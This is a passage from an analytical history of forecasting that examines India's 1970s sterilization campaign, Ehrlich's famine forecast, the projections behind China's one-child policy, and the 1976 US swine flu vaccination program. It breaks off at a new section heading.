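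On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of Emergency, after a court invalidated her election to parliament. She jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilization one of his main causes. According to Breakthrough Journal, he believed that fewer births would relieve pressure on land, jobs and housing and speed up industrialization.

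In April 1976 the government announced a national population policy. It raised cash payments for sterilization, tied part of the states' funding to their performance on family planning, and allowed states to make sterilization compulsory. No state's compulsory law took effect, but officials applied pressure in many other ways. States gave quotas to districts, which passed them on to teachers, police and clerks, who could lose pay or promotion if they brought in too few people. Police also rounded up men for sterilization. Many states required proof of sterilization for water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not had the operation, according to a magazine article reposted by PJ Media (2018).

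After Gandhi lost power, the new government appointed a commission under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, to investigate. Its figures show how the campaign ran past its own targets:

| Year to March | Target (million) | Sterilizations (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1977 | 4.3 | 8.1 |

Other accounts differ partly because they count different things. Breakthrough Journal's figure of over six million for 1976 roughly matches the number of vasectomies, while the Shah Commission's 8.1 million includes women. A PJ Media article gives more than eight million but dates them to 1975, a year too early.

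The commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, or about one in 6,000. That is probably an undercount, since officials with quotas had little reason to report deaths. The commission also received more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her party won almost no seats in the northern states, where the coercion had been worst. Sterilizations fell below one million the next year. The economist Pramod Kumar Sur found in 2021 that, decades later, children were still less likely to be vaccinated in places that had more sterilizations during the Emergency. This association does not prove that the campaign was the cause, but people who had learned to fear government clinics could plausibly have passed that fear on.

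The campaign had little visible effect on births. India's birth rate fell from about 34 per 1,000 in 1976 to 33 in 1977, and was close to 34 again by 1980. According to Breakthrough Journal, the population still grew by about 24% between 1971 and 1981, though a ten-year total is a poor test of a campaign that lasted less than two years.

Even a much more effective campaign could not have prevented the famine that Ehrlich forecast. If each of the 8.1 million operations had prevented two births by 1981, a generous assumption because many of the patients already had large families, the population would have been about 16 million, or 2.4%, smaller. By comparison, drought alone cut the 1965–66 harvest by about a fifth. Preventing births also reduces hunger slowly, because small children eat little and most of the food is saved only when they would have grown up. A government that expected famine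 in the 1970s needed fertilizer, seed and grain stocks.

### How much the foreign forecasts mattered

When the campaign peaked, India had just harvested a record grain crop and was filling its warehouses, so officials can hardly have been reacting to the famine date in Ehrlich's or the Paddocks' book. The Shah Commission traced the coercion to pressure from the top of the Indian government, competition between states to exceed their targets, and the Emergency, which silenced the courts and newspapers that might have stopped it.

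In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly gives foreigners a larger role. He shows that Western foundations, aid agencies and consultants had spent two decades promoting population control in poor countries, including the use of targets and payments, and that some continued to support India's program during the Emergency. Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976 and was pleased that India was acting "at long last".

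The United States had less direct influence at that point than conspiracy theories suggest. In December 1974 American officials completed National Security Study Memorandum 200 (NSSM 200), a classified study of how population growth affected US interests. NSSM 200 listed India among 13 countries for special attention, recommended that food aid take account of a country's efforts on population as well as food production, and warned against any appearance of coercion. President Gerald Ford adopted most of the study's recommendations in November 1975, five months after the Emergency began. But Washington had suspended development aid to India during the 1971 war with Pakistan and did not resume it until 1978, so it had little to withhold. The study documents what American officials wanted, but it is poor evidence of why India acted.

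Without the foreign forecasts, India would almost certainly still have had a family planning program, and Indira Gandhi would still have declared the Emergency to survive politically. Sanjay Gandhi would probably have found another cause or a smaller version of the same one. The forecasts contributed mainly before the Emergency, when two decades of alarm about population helped donors justify paying for a system that measured success by the number of operations performed. Once the Emergency had removed the legal and political limits, officials could use that system to force people to be sterilized.

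### The objections at the time

Many governments rejected the premise before the worst of the campaign. At the UN's World Population Conference in Bucharest in August 1974, the United States wanted countries to adopt targets for slower population growth. Developing countries, notably Algeria and Argentina, replied that poverty caused high birth rates and that rich countries were using population to avoid discussing trade and aid. The final plan set no global target and affirmed that couples should decide freely how many children to have. Karan Singh, India's health minister, popularized the slogan "development is the best contraceptive" at the conference. He went on to announce India's population policy in April 1976.

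In 1965, the economist Ester Boserup offered a rival theory of food supply, arguing that growing populations push farmers to cultivate land more intensively. Julian Simon, the economist who became Ehrlich's best-known opponent, at first favored lower birth rates but changed his mind around 1970. He came to believe that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find new supplies and substitutes, and that a larger population contains more people to find them. His argument explains part of the Green Revolution, but the new seeds also required public research and farmers needed government support, which prices alone would not have provided.

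In 1980 Ehrlich bet Simon that raw materials would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the loser would pay the difference between that amount and the metals' inflation-adjusted price in 1990. All five metals became cheaper. The basket lost about 58% of its real value, and Bauch recounts in *The Bomb That Never Went Off* that Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07 in October 1990.

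The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, so the result refutes the idea that population growth must quickly make metals scarcer. It shows little about the long run, because metal prices swing widely over a decade and were high in 1980. Katherine Kiel and colleagues calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900. Metal prices are also almost no evidence about famine, forests or the climate. Simon had better evidence about food in India's harvests, which had contradicted the famine forecast before the two men made their bet.

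### Ehrlich's defense

Ehrlich maintained that *The Population Bomb* had been broadly right and had helped by alerting people to the danger. If the warning did help prevent famine, the forecast was self-defeating, and the famine's absence would count in its favor. Ehrlich also pointed out that the book's detailed stories of future disaster were scenarios. They were, but in the prologue Ehrlich stated flatly that mass starvation would happen and that it was too late for any crash program to prevent it. Having ruled out prevention, Ehrlich can't later take credit for it.

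The dates do not support the claim either. Indian scientists were testing Mexican wheat varieties by 1963, and India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966. Farmers sowed the record 1968 wheat crop in the autumn of 1967 and were harvesting it around the time the book came out. Ehrlich's warnings might have encouraged later investment, but India had already chosen its agricultural policy.

The case that an earlier forecast helped is much stronger. In 1959 a team of American experts, sponsored by the Ford Foundation and working with Indian officials, projected that India would be 28 million tons short of its grain needs by 1965–66 if production kept growing at the existing rate. They recommended concentrating fertilizer, credit and advice in the most promising districts, and the government began such a program the next year. The team had stated the assumption behind its projection and proposed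 a remedy that could increase food supplies within a few years. The projection directed attention to farms, although India still needed enormous grain imports in 1966.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and his obituaries renewed the debate about him. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), in the journal *Nature*, describes him as a founder of the study of co-evolution, in which species shape one another's evolution, as well as the author of a controversial forecast. In *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death*, Olivia Nater (2026), who writes for Population Connection, an organization Ehrlich helped to found, complains that most coverage dwelt on the controversy. In December, Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticized a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that called Ehrlich a visionary without mentioning his support for compulsory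 sterilization in India.

Demsas is right that Ehrlich's scientific work does not excuse that omission. Ehrlich had publicly urged the United States to support a campaign much like India's, though he did not design or run India's himself. His concern about the loss of species should be judged on its own evidence, separately from the famine forecast. Governments in much of the world now worry about too few births rather than too many. In *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, Daniel Moss (2026) describes countries including Singapore, South Korea and China that now have very low birth rates and shrinking workforces, and are trying to persuade people to have more children.

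## Population projections and China's one-child policy

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party asked its members to have only one child per couple, and officials soon made this compulsory for most of the country. Party leaders had recently seen projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist, in which China's population passed four billion within a century. Song had learned about such projections from a Dutch mathematician whose research drew on warnings about the world's limited resources, the best known of which was *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Scholars disagree about how much the projections mattered, because Chinese women were already having less than half as many children as in 1970 and the leaders already wanted fewer births.

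### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, tracked *stocks*, which are amounts at a given moment, such as the number of people and factories, or the amount of farmland, pollution and minerals still in the ground. *Flows*, such as births, deaths and mining, raise or lower the stocks each year. *Feedback* occurs when a stock affects its own flows. A larger population has more births and so grows faster, but it may run short of food, which raises deaths.

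In the model, the world has a fixed stock of non-renewable resources. In the standard run, industry grows until resources become expensive to extract, then shrinks. Food production and health care shrink with it, and population falls before 2100.

Suppose the world has enough of a metal for 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 4% a year. The metal then runs out in about 60 years. Doubling the stock adds only 16 years. But if manufacturers also use 4% less metal per product each year, total use stops growing and the original stock lasts 250 years.

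The main criticism of World3 was that it let demand compound but not technical improvement, and had no prices to encourage people to find substitutes. The economist William Nordhaus criticized a similar model by Jay Forrester, who had founded the method. He complained in 1973 that Forrester had predicted, without reference to economic theory or data, that living standards would peak in 1990 (quoted in MacroBusiness, *Dr Keen*, 2020).

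*The Limits to Growth* was more careful than its reputation suggests. Jonah Sinick, who reviewed it for MIRI, an AI research institute, found its core claim to be that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. This conditional claim was a projection, although many readers took it as a forecast. The book also discussed resource substitution at length.

### From missiles to births

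Song had studied cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems, in Moscow. The writer Matt Ridley, retelling research by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, writes that Song heard about *The Limits to Growth* over a beer with the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder at a 1978 congress in Helsinki. A Wall Street Journal report, carried in Chinese by Wenxuecity (2024), dates their first meeting to 1975, when Song visited Olsder's university in the Netherlands. Olsder told the newspaper they had discussed applying mathematical models to birth rates.

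Control theory deals with steering a system towards a target. Engineers guiding a missile know its position and speed, have equations for how these change, and calculate the thrust that will bring it to the target. Song treated the number of people of each age as the position and the birth rate as the thrust.

The calculation starts with the age structure. Each year, everyone who survives becomes a year older, and the number of births is

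births = β × Σ h(a)W(a)

Here W(a) is the number of women aged a, and h(a) is the share of a woman's lifetime childbearing that falls at that age. The *total fertility rate*, β, is the number of children the average woman would have over her life at current rates. Demographers had long used the same arithmetic. Song's innovation was to treat β as something the state could set, the way an engineer sets a rocket's thrust. Unlike World3, Song's model did not let family size respond to income or to anything else that happened to families.

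Song's group used the model to project the population over a century at several constant fertility rates. The table gives rounded totals and a simpler calculation of how a group of 1,000 women would grow or shrink over four generations.

| Children per woman | China's population in 2080 (billion) | Women after four generations, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.3 | 4,160 |
| 2.3 | 2.1 | 1,440 |
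| 2.0 | 1.5 | 820 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 260 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 50 |

The last column is based on a replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman, slightly above two because some girls die young and more boys than girls are born. At 2.3 children, each generation is 2.3/2.1 times the size of the last, so 1,000 people become 1,000 × (2.3/2.1)⁴, or about 1,440, after four generations. At 1.9 children, the result is 670. A difference of 0.4 children per woman therefore more than doubles the size of the fourth generation. The population totals differ less because a century is shorter than four full generations and older people are still alive.

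Song's data were not accurate enough for a hundred-year projection. The fertility rate of 3.0 came from a 1975 survey, and better data later put that year's rate at about 3.6, according to *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018). Song and a co-author responded in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection, but holding fertility at 3.6 instead of 3.0 would double the size of the fourth generation. The more serious problem was that fertility had already fallen to 2.72 by 1978, so the projection of 4.3 billion assumed that fertility would rise again and then stay constant for a hundred years.

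The projections alone could not determine which fertility rate China should choose, so Song's group separately estimated the optimum population for about 2080, at 700 million or less. Of the rates in the table, only one child per woman would bring the population that low by then. If the target had been 1.5 billion, two children per woman would have been low enough. The case for a one-child limit thus depended heavily on the estimated optimum, which required guessing what China could produce a century later.

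### How the projections reached the leaders

Song and a colleague presented six population scenarios at a national symposium in Chengdu in 1979. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) recounts that most of the social scientists there had only cautious, qualitative arguments to offer in response. Mao's Red Guards had persecuted social scientists during the Cultural Revolution, while the state partly protected scientists who did military work. Song also had access to computers, which few others had, and the backing of Mao's trusted science adviser, Qian Xuesen.

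Late that year Song began reporting the results to officials. The Kanebridge News reprint of the Wall Street Journal article gives the main figure as 4.26 billion people by 2080, nearly the world's population at the time. In February 1980 the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, called one child per couple the "only and best way" to ease the coming peak in births. The party issued its open letter on 25 September.

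In 1979 the social scientist Liang Zhongtang proposed a gentler alternative to the one-child policy, a two-child limit with late marriage and long gaps between births. John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that this could keep the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. The actual population that year was about 1.27 billion, despite the one-child policy. The calculation assumed that couples would comply, so Liang's plan might have missed the target too, but the stricter rule was not clearly necessary to meet it.

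Soon after the decision, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated in *Population and Employment in China* (1982) that even if fertility had dropped to replacement in 1980, the population would still have reached 1.22 billion in 2000 and passed 1.5 billion by 2075. The growth comes from *momentum*. A country with many children will soon have many parents, so its population keeps growing even if each couple has only two children. Keyfitz also warned that a one-child policy would leave China with an awkward age structure around 2040, when the large generation born in the 1960s would need support in old age.

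A two-child limit would also have been easier to adjust. Leaders could have tightened it if births rose too far, whereas relaxing a one-child limit later could not restore the births it had already prevented.

### How much Song mattered

Greenhalgh makes the strongest claim for Song's influence. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* describes aerospace engineers who "hijacked" population policy. According to the abstract of Greenhalgh's earlier article, *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Song persuaded the leaders that a one-child rule for nearly everyone was the only solution, and the appeal to science broke a political deadlock.

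China had been restricting births for years before the one-child policy. From the early 1970s, its "later, longer, fewer" campaign pressed couples to marry late, space their children and have fewer of them. Gu and Cai (2011) report that fertility fell from 5.81 children per woman in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978. Economic development contributed to the decline, and economists' estimates of the campaign's share range from about 30% to half. The campaign was already coercive. Local workers recorded women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorized pregnancies until they had abortions.

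The timing also limits how much of the policy Song can have caused. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, note that leaders were considering a one-child rule in 1978, as part of Deng Xiaoping's effort to raise income per person. Song began reporting to officials only in late 1979, but doctors sterilized 5.3 million women during that year, more than twice as many as in 1978. Leaders also had good reason to expect more births, because the large generation born in the 1960s was reaching childbearing age.

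Without Song, China would almost certainly have kept coercive birth control. Olsder also thinks some population policy would have come anyway, perhaps a little later. The projections more plausibly helped the leaders choose one child over two and apply the limit almost everywhere, because they made Liang's compromise look reckless. That influence was narrower than control of the whole policy, but it affected hundreds of millions of families.

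### What the policy did

In 1983, doctors in China performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations. The number of sterilizations was about two and a half times India's total in the worst year of its Emergency. Officials forced many women to undergo these operations. Some parents who wanted a son abandoned or killed baby girls, and later aborted female fetuses, which left China with many more young men than women.

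Fertility nevertheless fluctuated for most of the 1980s, partly because the government had relaxed the late-marriage rules of the 1970s, so couples married and had their first child sooner. In 1984, rural resistance led the government to let some couples have a second child, often those whose first was a girl. In 1991 it tightened enforcement by denying promotion to local officials who missed their birth targets, and fertility fell below replacement. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the promotion rule explains close to half of the fertility decline in the 1990s.

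### The 400 million births

The Chinese government has long said that its birth control program prevented 400 million births. The figure is based on a study that the family planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and compared it with the actual rates to estimate that 338 million births had been prevented. Officials later raised this to 400 million and began counting from 1980 instead of 1970, which credited the entire number to the one-child policy.

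Like the utilities, the commission extended a trend long after conditions had changed. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory program. By 1998 those countries averaged 22 births per 1,000 people, while the commission's projection was still above 28. Incomes, education and cities also grew faster in China than in those countries, which would have lowered births further.

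Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, replied that the critics had never made their own estimate. Goodkind applied other countries' fertility to China to estimate how much birth control since 1970 had reduced the 2015 population. The reduction was 360 million using Vietnam's fertility and 520 million using that of the critics' 16 countries. The second calculation attributed about 400 million to the one-child era. The effect compounds, as in Song's runs. From 2012, most of the births averted each year would have been to women who were themselves never born.

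Wang and colleagues could reproduce the 400 million only by assuming that fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 children per woman in a single year, 1980. When they assumed a rise to between 3.0 and 3.5 instead, they got 130 to 239 million, though they don't consider any such estimate reliable.

Goodkind has a good argument that coercion mattered after 1980. When China's fertility rate reached 1.5, its income per person was less than a third of what Thailand's was at the same fertility rate. But the jump in fertility to 4.6 is implausible, and the realistic alternative in 1980 was Liang's two-child limit, not the end of birth control. Compared with that limit, the one-child policy probably prevented far fewer than 400 million births.

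### The rebound that never came

Forecasts also helped keep the policy in place. Surveys in the early 1990s found fertility of 1.5 to 1.7 children per woman, but most experts assumed that parents were hiding births, and the government used an estimate of about 1.8. It also expected fertility to rebound if it relaxed the limit. In 2004 the demographer Guo Zhigang argued that fertility had already fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s. Most colleagues disagreed, but later census data supported him.

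In 2011 a team led by the demographer Zhai Zhenwu began studying what would happen if China let every couple have two children from 2012. The team forecast a peak of 49.95 million births a year, far above other scholars' estimates. Influenced by this forecast, the government chose a pilot in 2013 that covered only about 12% as many couples as a universal policy would have. After China allowed all couples to have two children in 2016, annual births rose from 16.5 million to only about 18 million. Guo and colleagues conclude that China relaxed the policy more than ten years too late.

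Forecasters still expected too many births when the one-child policy ended. Yi (2026), in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, cites a projection from that time of 14.33 million births in 2025. The actual number was 7.92 million, down 17% from 2024. Deaths reached 11.3 million, and the population shrank by 3.4 million to 1.405 billion, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026).

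The one-child policy is partly responsible for China's low fertility, because it reduced the number of women who are now of childbearing age and made small families normal. But housing and childcare are also expensive, and motherhood damages women's careers. South Korea and Taiwan have very low fertility too, though neither had such a policy. Since 2025 the Chinese government has offered parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. The United Nations projects that China's population could fall to 800 million by 2100 (Ford 2026, *China*). The government is now trying to prevent this decline, although it would leave the population slightly above the optimum that Song's group recommended for 2080.

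## The 1976 swine flu forecast and the US vaccination program

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American against a new strain of influenza, because scientists feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the program that December because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed a rare form of paralysis. Joseph Califano, health secretary under the next president, asked two Harvard professors to study the decision behind the program. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), reconstructs it from official files and interviews with the participants.

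### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the one who died. Later tests raised the number of cases to 13, and an antibody survey suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. The virus had evidently spread from person to person, on a scale nobody had reported since the 1920s.

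The virus's surface proteins differed from those of the flu strains then circulating, so recent infections gave no protection, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change in surface proteins. Scientists also believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. But no laboratory test could show how deadly the new virus was. The swine-type flu of the 1920s had been mild, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims.

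Investigators checked the towns around Fort Dix, other army camps and, through the World Health Organization (WHO), other countries, and found no spread beyond the camp. Even at Fort Dix, the new cases were all of the ordinary Victoria strain.

Many specialists were already expecting a pandemic. That same week the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which made the next one due in 1979. He was extrapolating from two intervals, and specialists disagreed about whether the virus of the 1940s was a new type. A historical review that Neustadt and Fineberg cite found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, 24 years apart on average. Including ten possible ones cut the average to 12 years. The baseline probability of a pandemic in any single year would therefore have been about 4% to 8%. Forecasters had reason to raise that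 estimate after the Fort Dix outbreak and to lower it again when the virus failed to spread.

### How the probability disappeared

CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, although Kilbourne thought one very likely. None of them stated a number at the meeting, and they told Neustadt and Fineberg their odds only afterwards, when hindsight may have lowered them. But Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts while the outcome was still unknown, and used a probability of 10%.

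Over the next two weeks officials passed the forecast up to the president:

| Date | Who | How they described the chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CDC's advisers, privately | Mostly 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, CDC's director, in a memorandum for Washington | "A strong possibility" |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a health official, answering Health Secretary David Mathews | "Unknown" |
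| 15 March | Mathews, in a note to the budget director | Evidence that there "will be" a major epidemic |
| 24 March | Ford, to the public | "A very real possibility" |

Mathews also wrote in his note that the virus would kill one million Americans, about twice the toll of 1918 in a population that had doubled. This prediction merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each outcome independently had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500.

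Sencer's memorandum listed the death toll of the 1918 pandemic among the relevant facts, though it did not predict a repeat. Its phrase "strong possibility" also poorly described odds that most of the advisers put at 20% or less. By Murphy's standard of consistency, the memorandum was a bad forecast regardless of the outcome.

The doctors left out numbers because they thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgement they could not support with laboratory evidence. But the omission made the politicians more inclined to act. Mathews reasoned that an "unknown" probability had to be greater than zero, and that no government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had not acted because the odds had seemed too low. One of Ford's aides remembered the memorandum as "a gun to our head", because someone would leak it if the president refused to act.

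On 24 March, Ford asked a group of scientists whether anyone objected to the vaccination program, then offered to see doubters alone in his office, but nobody came. Several of the scientists thought the decision had already been made and that they were there for show. Officials had not invited Russell Alexander, the CDC adviser who most wanted to wait for more evidence. Ford announced the program that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

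### What the odds justified

In his memorandum, Sencer described the situation as "go or no go" and set one deadline for deciding both whether to order the vaccine and whether to administer it. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an order within about two weeks, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate 200 million people.

A rough calculation with the cost-loss rule shows why the difference mattered. Schoenbaum and colleagues estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if the government did nothing. Suppose half the population accepts the vaccine and it protects 70% of recipients, about what experts expected of flu vaccines. Vaccinating in time would then avoid 35% of the loss, or $2.1 billion. Sencer expected the vaccine to cost $100 million, and suppose giving it costs another $100 million.

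The government could also buy the vaccine but give it only if the virus reappeared. Some people would then catch flu before their injection, so the vaccine would do less good. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, if waiting reduces the vaccine's benefit by a fifth or by four-fifths.

| Chance of an epidemic | Do nothing | Vaccinate everyone at once | Buy and wait, losing a fifth | Buy and wait, losing four-fifths |
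|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 278 | 188 | 214 |
| 10% | 600 | 590 | 542 | 668 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 980 | 984 | 1,236 |

The best plan depended on both the probability of an epidemic and how quickly the country could vaccinate. If it could vaccinate quickly, buying the vaccine was worthwhile when the probability was above about 6%, but vaccinating at once was better than waiting only above about 19%. Across most of the range of the advisers' estimates, the best plan was to order the vaccine and hold it. If the country could only vaccinate slowly, waiting was never the best choice, and vaccinating at once was worthwhile above about 10%.

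Severity also mattered, because if the epidemic cost ten times as much, vaccinating at once would beat waiting at any probability above about 2%. This is the best argument for what Sencer did, but it holds only if the chance of an exceptionally severe pandemic, not just any pandemic, was above that threshold. If the chance of spread was 10% and one pandemic in 50 was that severe, the probability was only 0.2%.

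The analysis published by Schoenbaum and colleagues did not support Ford's plan either. Assuming a 10% probability of an epidemic, they found that offering the vaccine to the whole population would not bring the largest net benefit. A program for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. In a Gallup poll that August, only about 53% of Americans said they intended to get it.

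### Alexander's question

Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. At the meeting on 10 March, he asked at what point CDC would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He wanted an answer that covered both the progress of the preparations and the course of the disease. A New York Times reporter who was there remembered that he asked seriously and that nobody answered.

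Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had discussed stockpiling with his staff the day before and rejected it. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, but flu develops within days of infection, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics opened. A senior colleague also warned Sencer of the political risk if people died and it came out that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". The deputy budget director at the White House saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

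In April Alexander wrote to Sencer proposing September as the date for a decision. If no significant outbreaks had occurred by then, there would still be time to be cautious, and if the virus had returned, "the subject is dead". The date was sensible because the Southern Hemisphere's winter would show whether the virus was spreading while American manufacturers were still filling their orders. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, made the same case. He proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a neighbourhood in a day or two.

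CDC replied with a short study in which its staff assumed that vaccinating the country would take two to three months and that a pandemic strain would be widespread in less than two. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the staff also assumed a six-day working week and did not consider training reserve workers in advance. One sceptical state health commissioner told them that within six weeks his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach.

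Sencer's doubts about speed were reasonable. In the program's busiest week, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, giving 146 million doses, enough for every adult, would have taken 23 weeks. People would have been more eager to get vaccinated during a real epidemic, but nobody had shown that the clinics could handle the demand. Sencer's own plan was open to the same doubt, because a campaign that began in October and moved at that pace would have lasted until March, the end of the flu season.

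Other governments committed to smaller programs. Britain vaccinated high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Canada's advisers recommended the vaccine for about half the population and left out healthy children and most adults between 40 and 65.

### Field trials, insurers and coincidental deaths

The program depended on one dose per person. In field trials that spring, a single dose worked for adults, but neither type of vaccine worked well for children in one dose. Whole-virus vaccine protected them but often caused sore arms or fever, while split-virus vaccine caused fewer side effects but did not protect them. Two doses of the split-virus vaccine eventually proved effective, but by November there was enough for only about 4 million of the 57 million children. In March, outside scientists had suggested testing a second dose, but the organisers had not taken up the idea.

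In June the manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the vaccine. They feared the cost of defending millions of lawsuits, including baseless ones, and had no experience to base an estimate on. The manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine. A CDC official had raised the liability problem in January, before the outbreak, but nobody in the health department had spoken to an insurance company.

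This dispute gave the government the pause Alexander had wanted, but officials had not agreed on what evidence would change their minds. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought the odds were falling week by week. If someone had told Ford in March that the probability was 10%, Cooper would have had to give him a lower number in July.

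Congress was reluctant to protect drug companies and insurers from lawsuits over a vaccine for a disease that had disappeared. At the start of August, people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unknown illness, later named Legionnaires' disease. Swine flu was a suspected cause for four days, until CDC ruled it out on 5 August. The outbreak still saved the vaccination program by prompting Congress to pass a law on 10 August that let people sue only the federal government over the vaccine.

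Vaccinations began on 1 October. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programs. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some would inevitably die soon after a vaccination. Its staff had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, partly because they feared that a warning would lead fewer people to get vaccinated. The states soon resumed their programs, but the share of people who intended to get vaccinated kept falling.

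### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually spreads upwards from the legs, after getting the vaccine. About 5,000 Americans developed the syndrome in a normal year, so a few cases did not show that the vaccine was the cause. But more reports followed, and the CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states. In mid-December a CDC official estimated that the rate among vaccinated people was four times the normal one. By January the estimate had risen to 11 times the normal rate, or about one case per 105,000 vaccinations and one death per 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, that is about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

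Not all of Sencer's advisers were convinced that the vaccine was responsible. But clinics had to tell people the risks, and nobody could yet say what this risk was. On 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the program, and the mass campaign never resumed.

Later researchers mostly confirmed the link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. In 1979 Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at CDC estimated just under one excess case per 100,000 vaccinations. Critics objected that publicity had led doctors to look harder for the syndrome in vaccinated patients, and that some diagnoses were doubtful. Alexander Langmuir, a former chief epidemiologist at CDC, re-analysed the records in 1984 and still found a raised risk in the first six weeks after vaccination. In 1991 another team re-examined medical records in Michigan and Minnesota and found about seven times the normal rate over those six weeks.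 The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2003 that the evidence favoured a causal link, although nobody has established the mechanism.

A risk of this size would not have been a good reason to refuse the vaccine during a pandemic. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, or about one in 2,900. In a similar pandemic, a vaccine that prevented 70% of these deaths would save almost 500 people for every one it killed. Judged by deaths alone, it would be worth taking if the probability of such a pandemic were above about 0.2%. The threshold would be higher for healthy young adults, who are much less likely to die of flu. But by December 1976 investigators had gone ten months without finding sustained human spread anywhere, so even a very small risk was hard to justify.

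### A bad outcome or a bad decision

In 2006 Sencer and Donald Millar, who had managed the program at CDC, defended it by arguing that overreacting is better than doing too little when lives are at stake, and that the government had rightly put protecting the public ahead of its own political risk. They were right that one false alarm does not show that the decision was bad, since with a 10% chance of a pandemic, nine in ten such alarms would be false.

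This argument supports ordering the vaccine, which Neustadt and Fineberg also thought reasonable at the first hint of a killer virus. They objected to injecting people with it without evidence of danger, and called all-out action in those circumstances a mistake. Sencer and Millar's principle does not answer that objection, because Alexander and Sabin also wanted to act. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that the government had failed to separate this step from the decision to immunize everyone.

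In March, the decision to vaccinate everyone was questionable but defensible, at least for someone who feared a severe pandemic and doubted that clinics could work quickly. Continuing without a trigger was much harder to defend by July, when children could not have the vaccine, the virus had not reappeared, and officials had no numerical estimate of the risk to revise. Sencer also put the CDC's reputation at risk. One network's science reporter said the agency had been almost the last in Washington that journalists trusted completely.

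In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have tied mass vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They would also have liked officials to state probabilities, because experts who give different numbers have to explain why. Since doctors disliked stating probabilities, Neustadt and Fineberg consider Alexander's question the next best thing. They think officials should answer it in writing before committing, by listing what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead.

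### Later flu vaccine decisions

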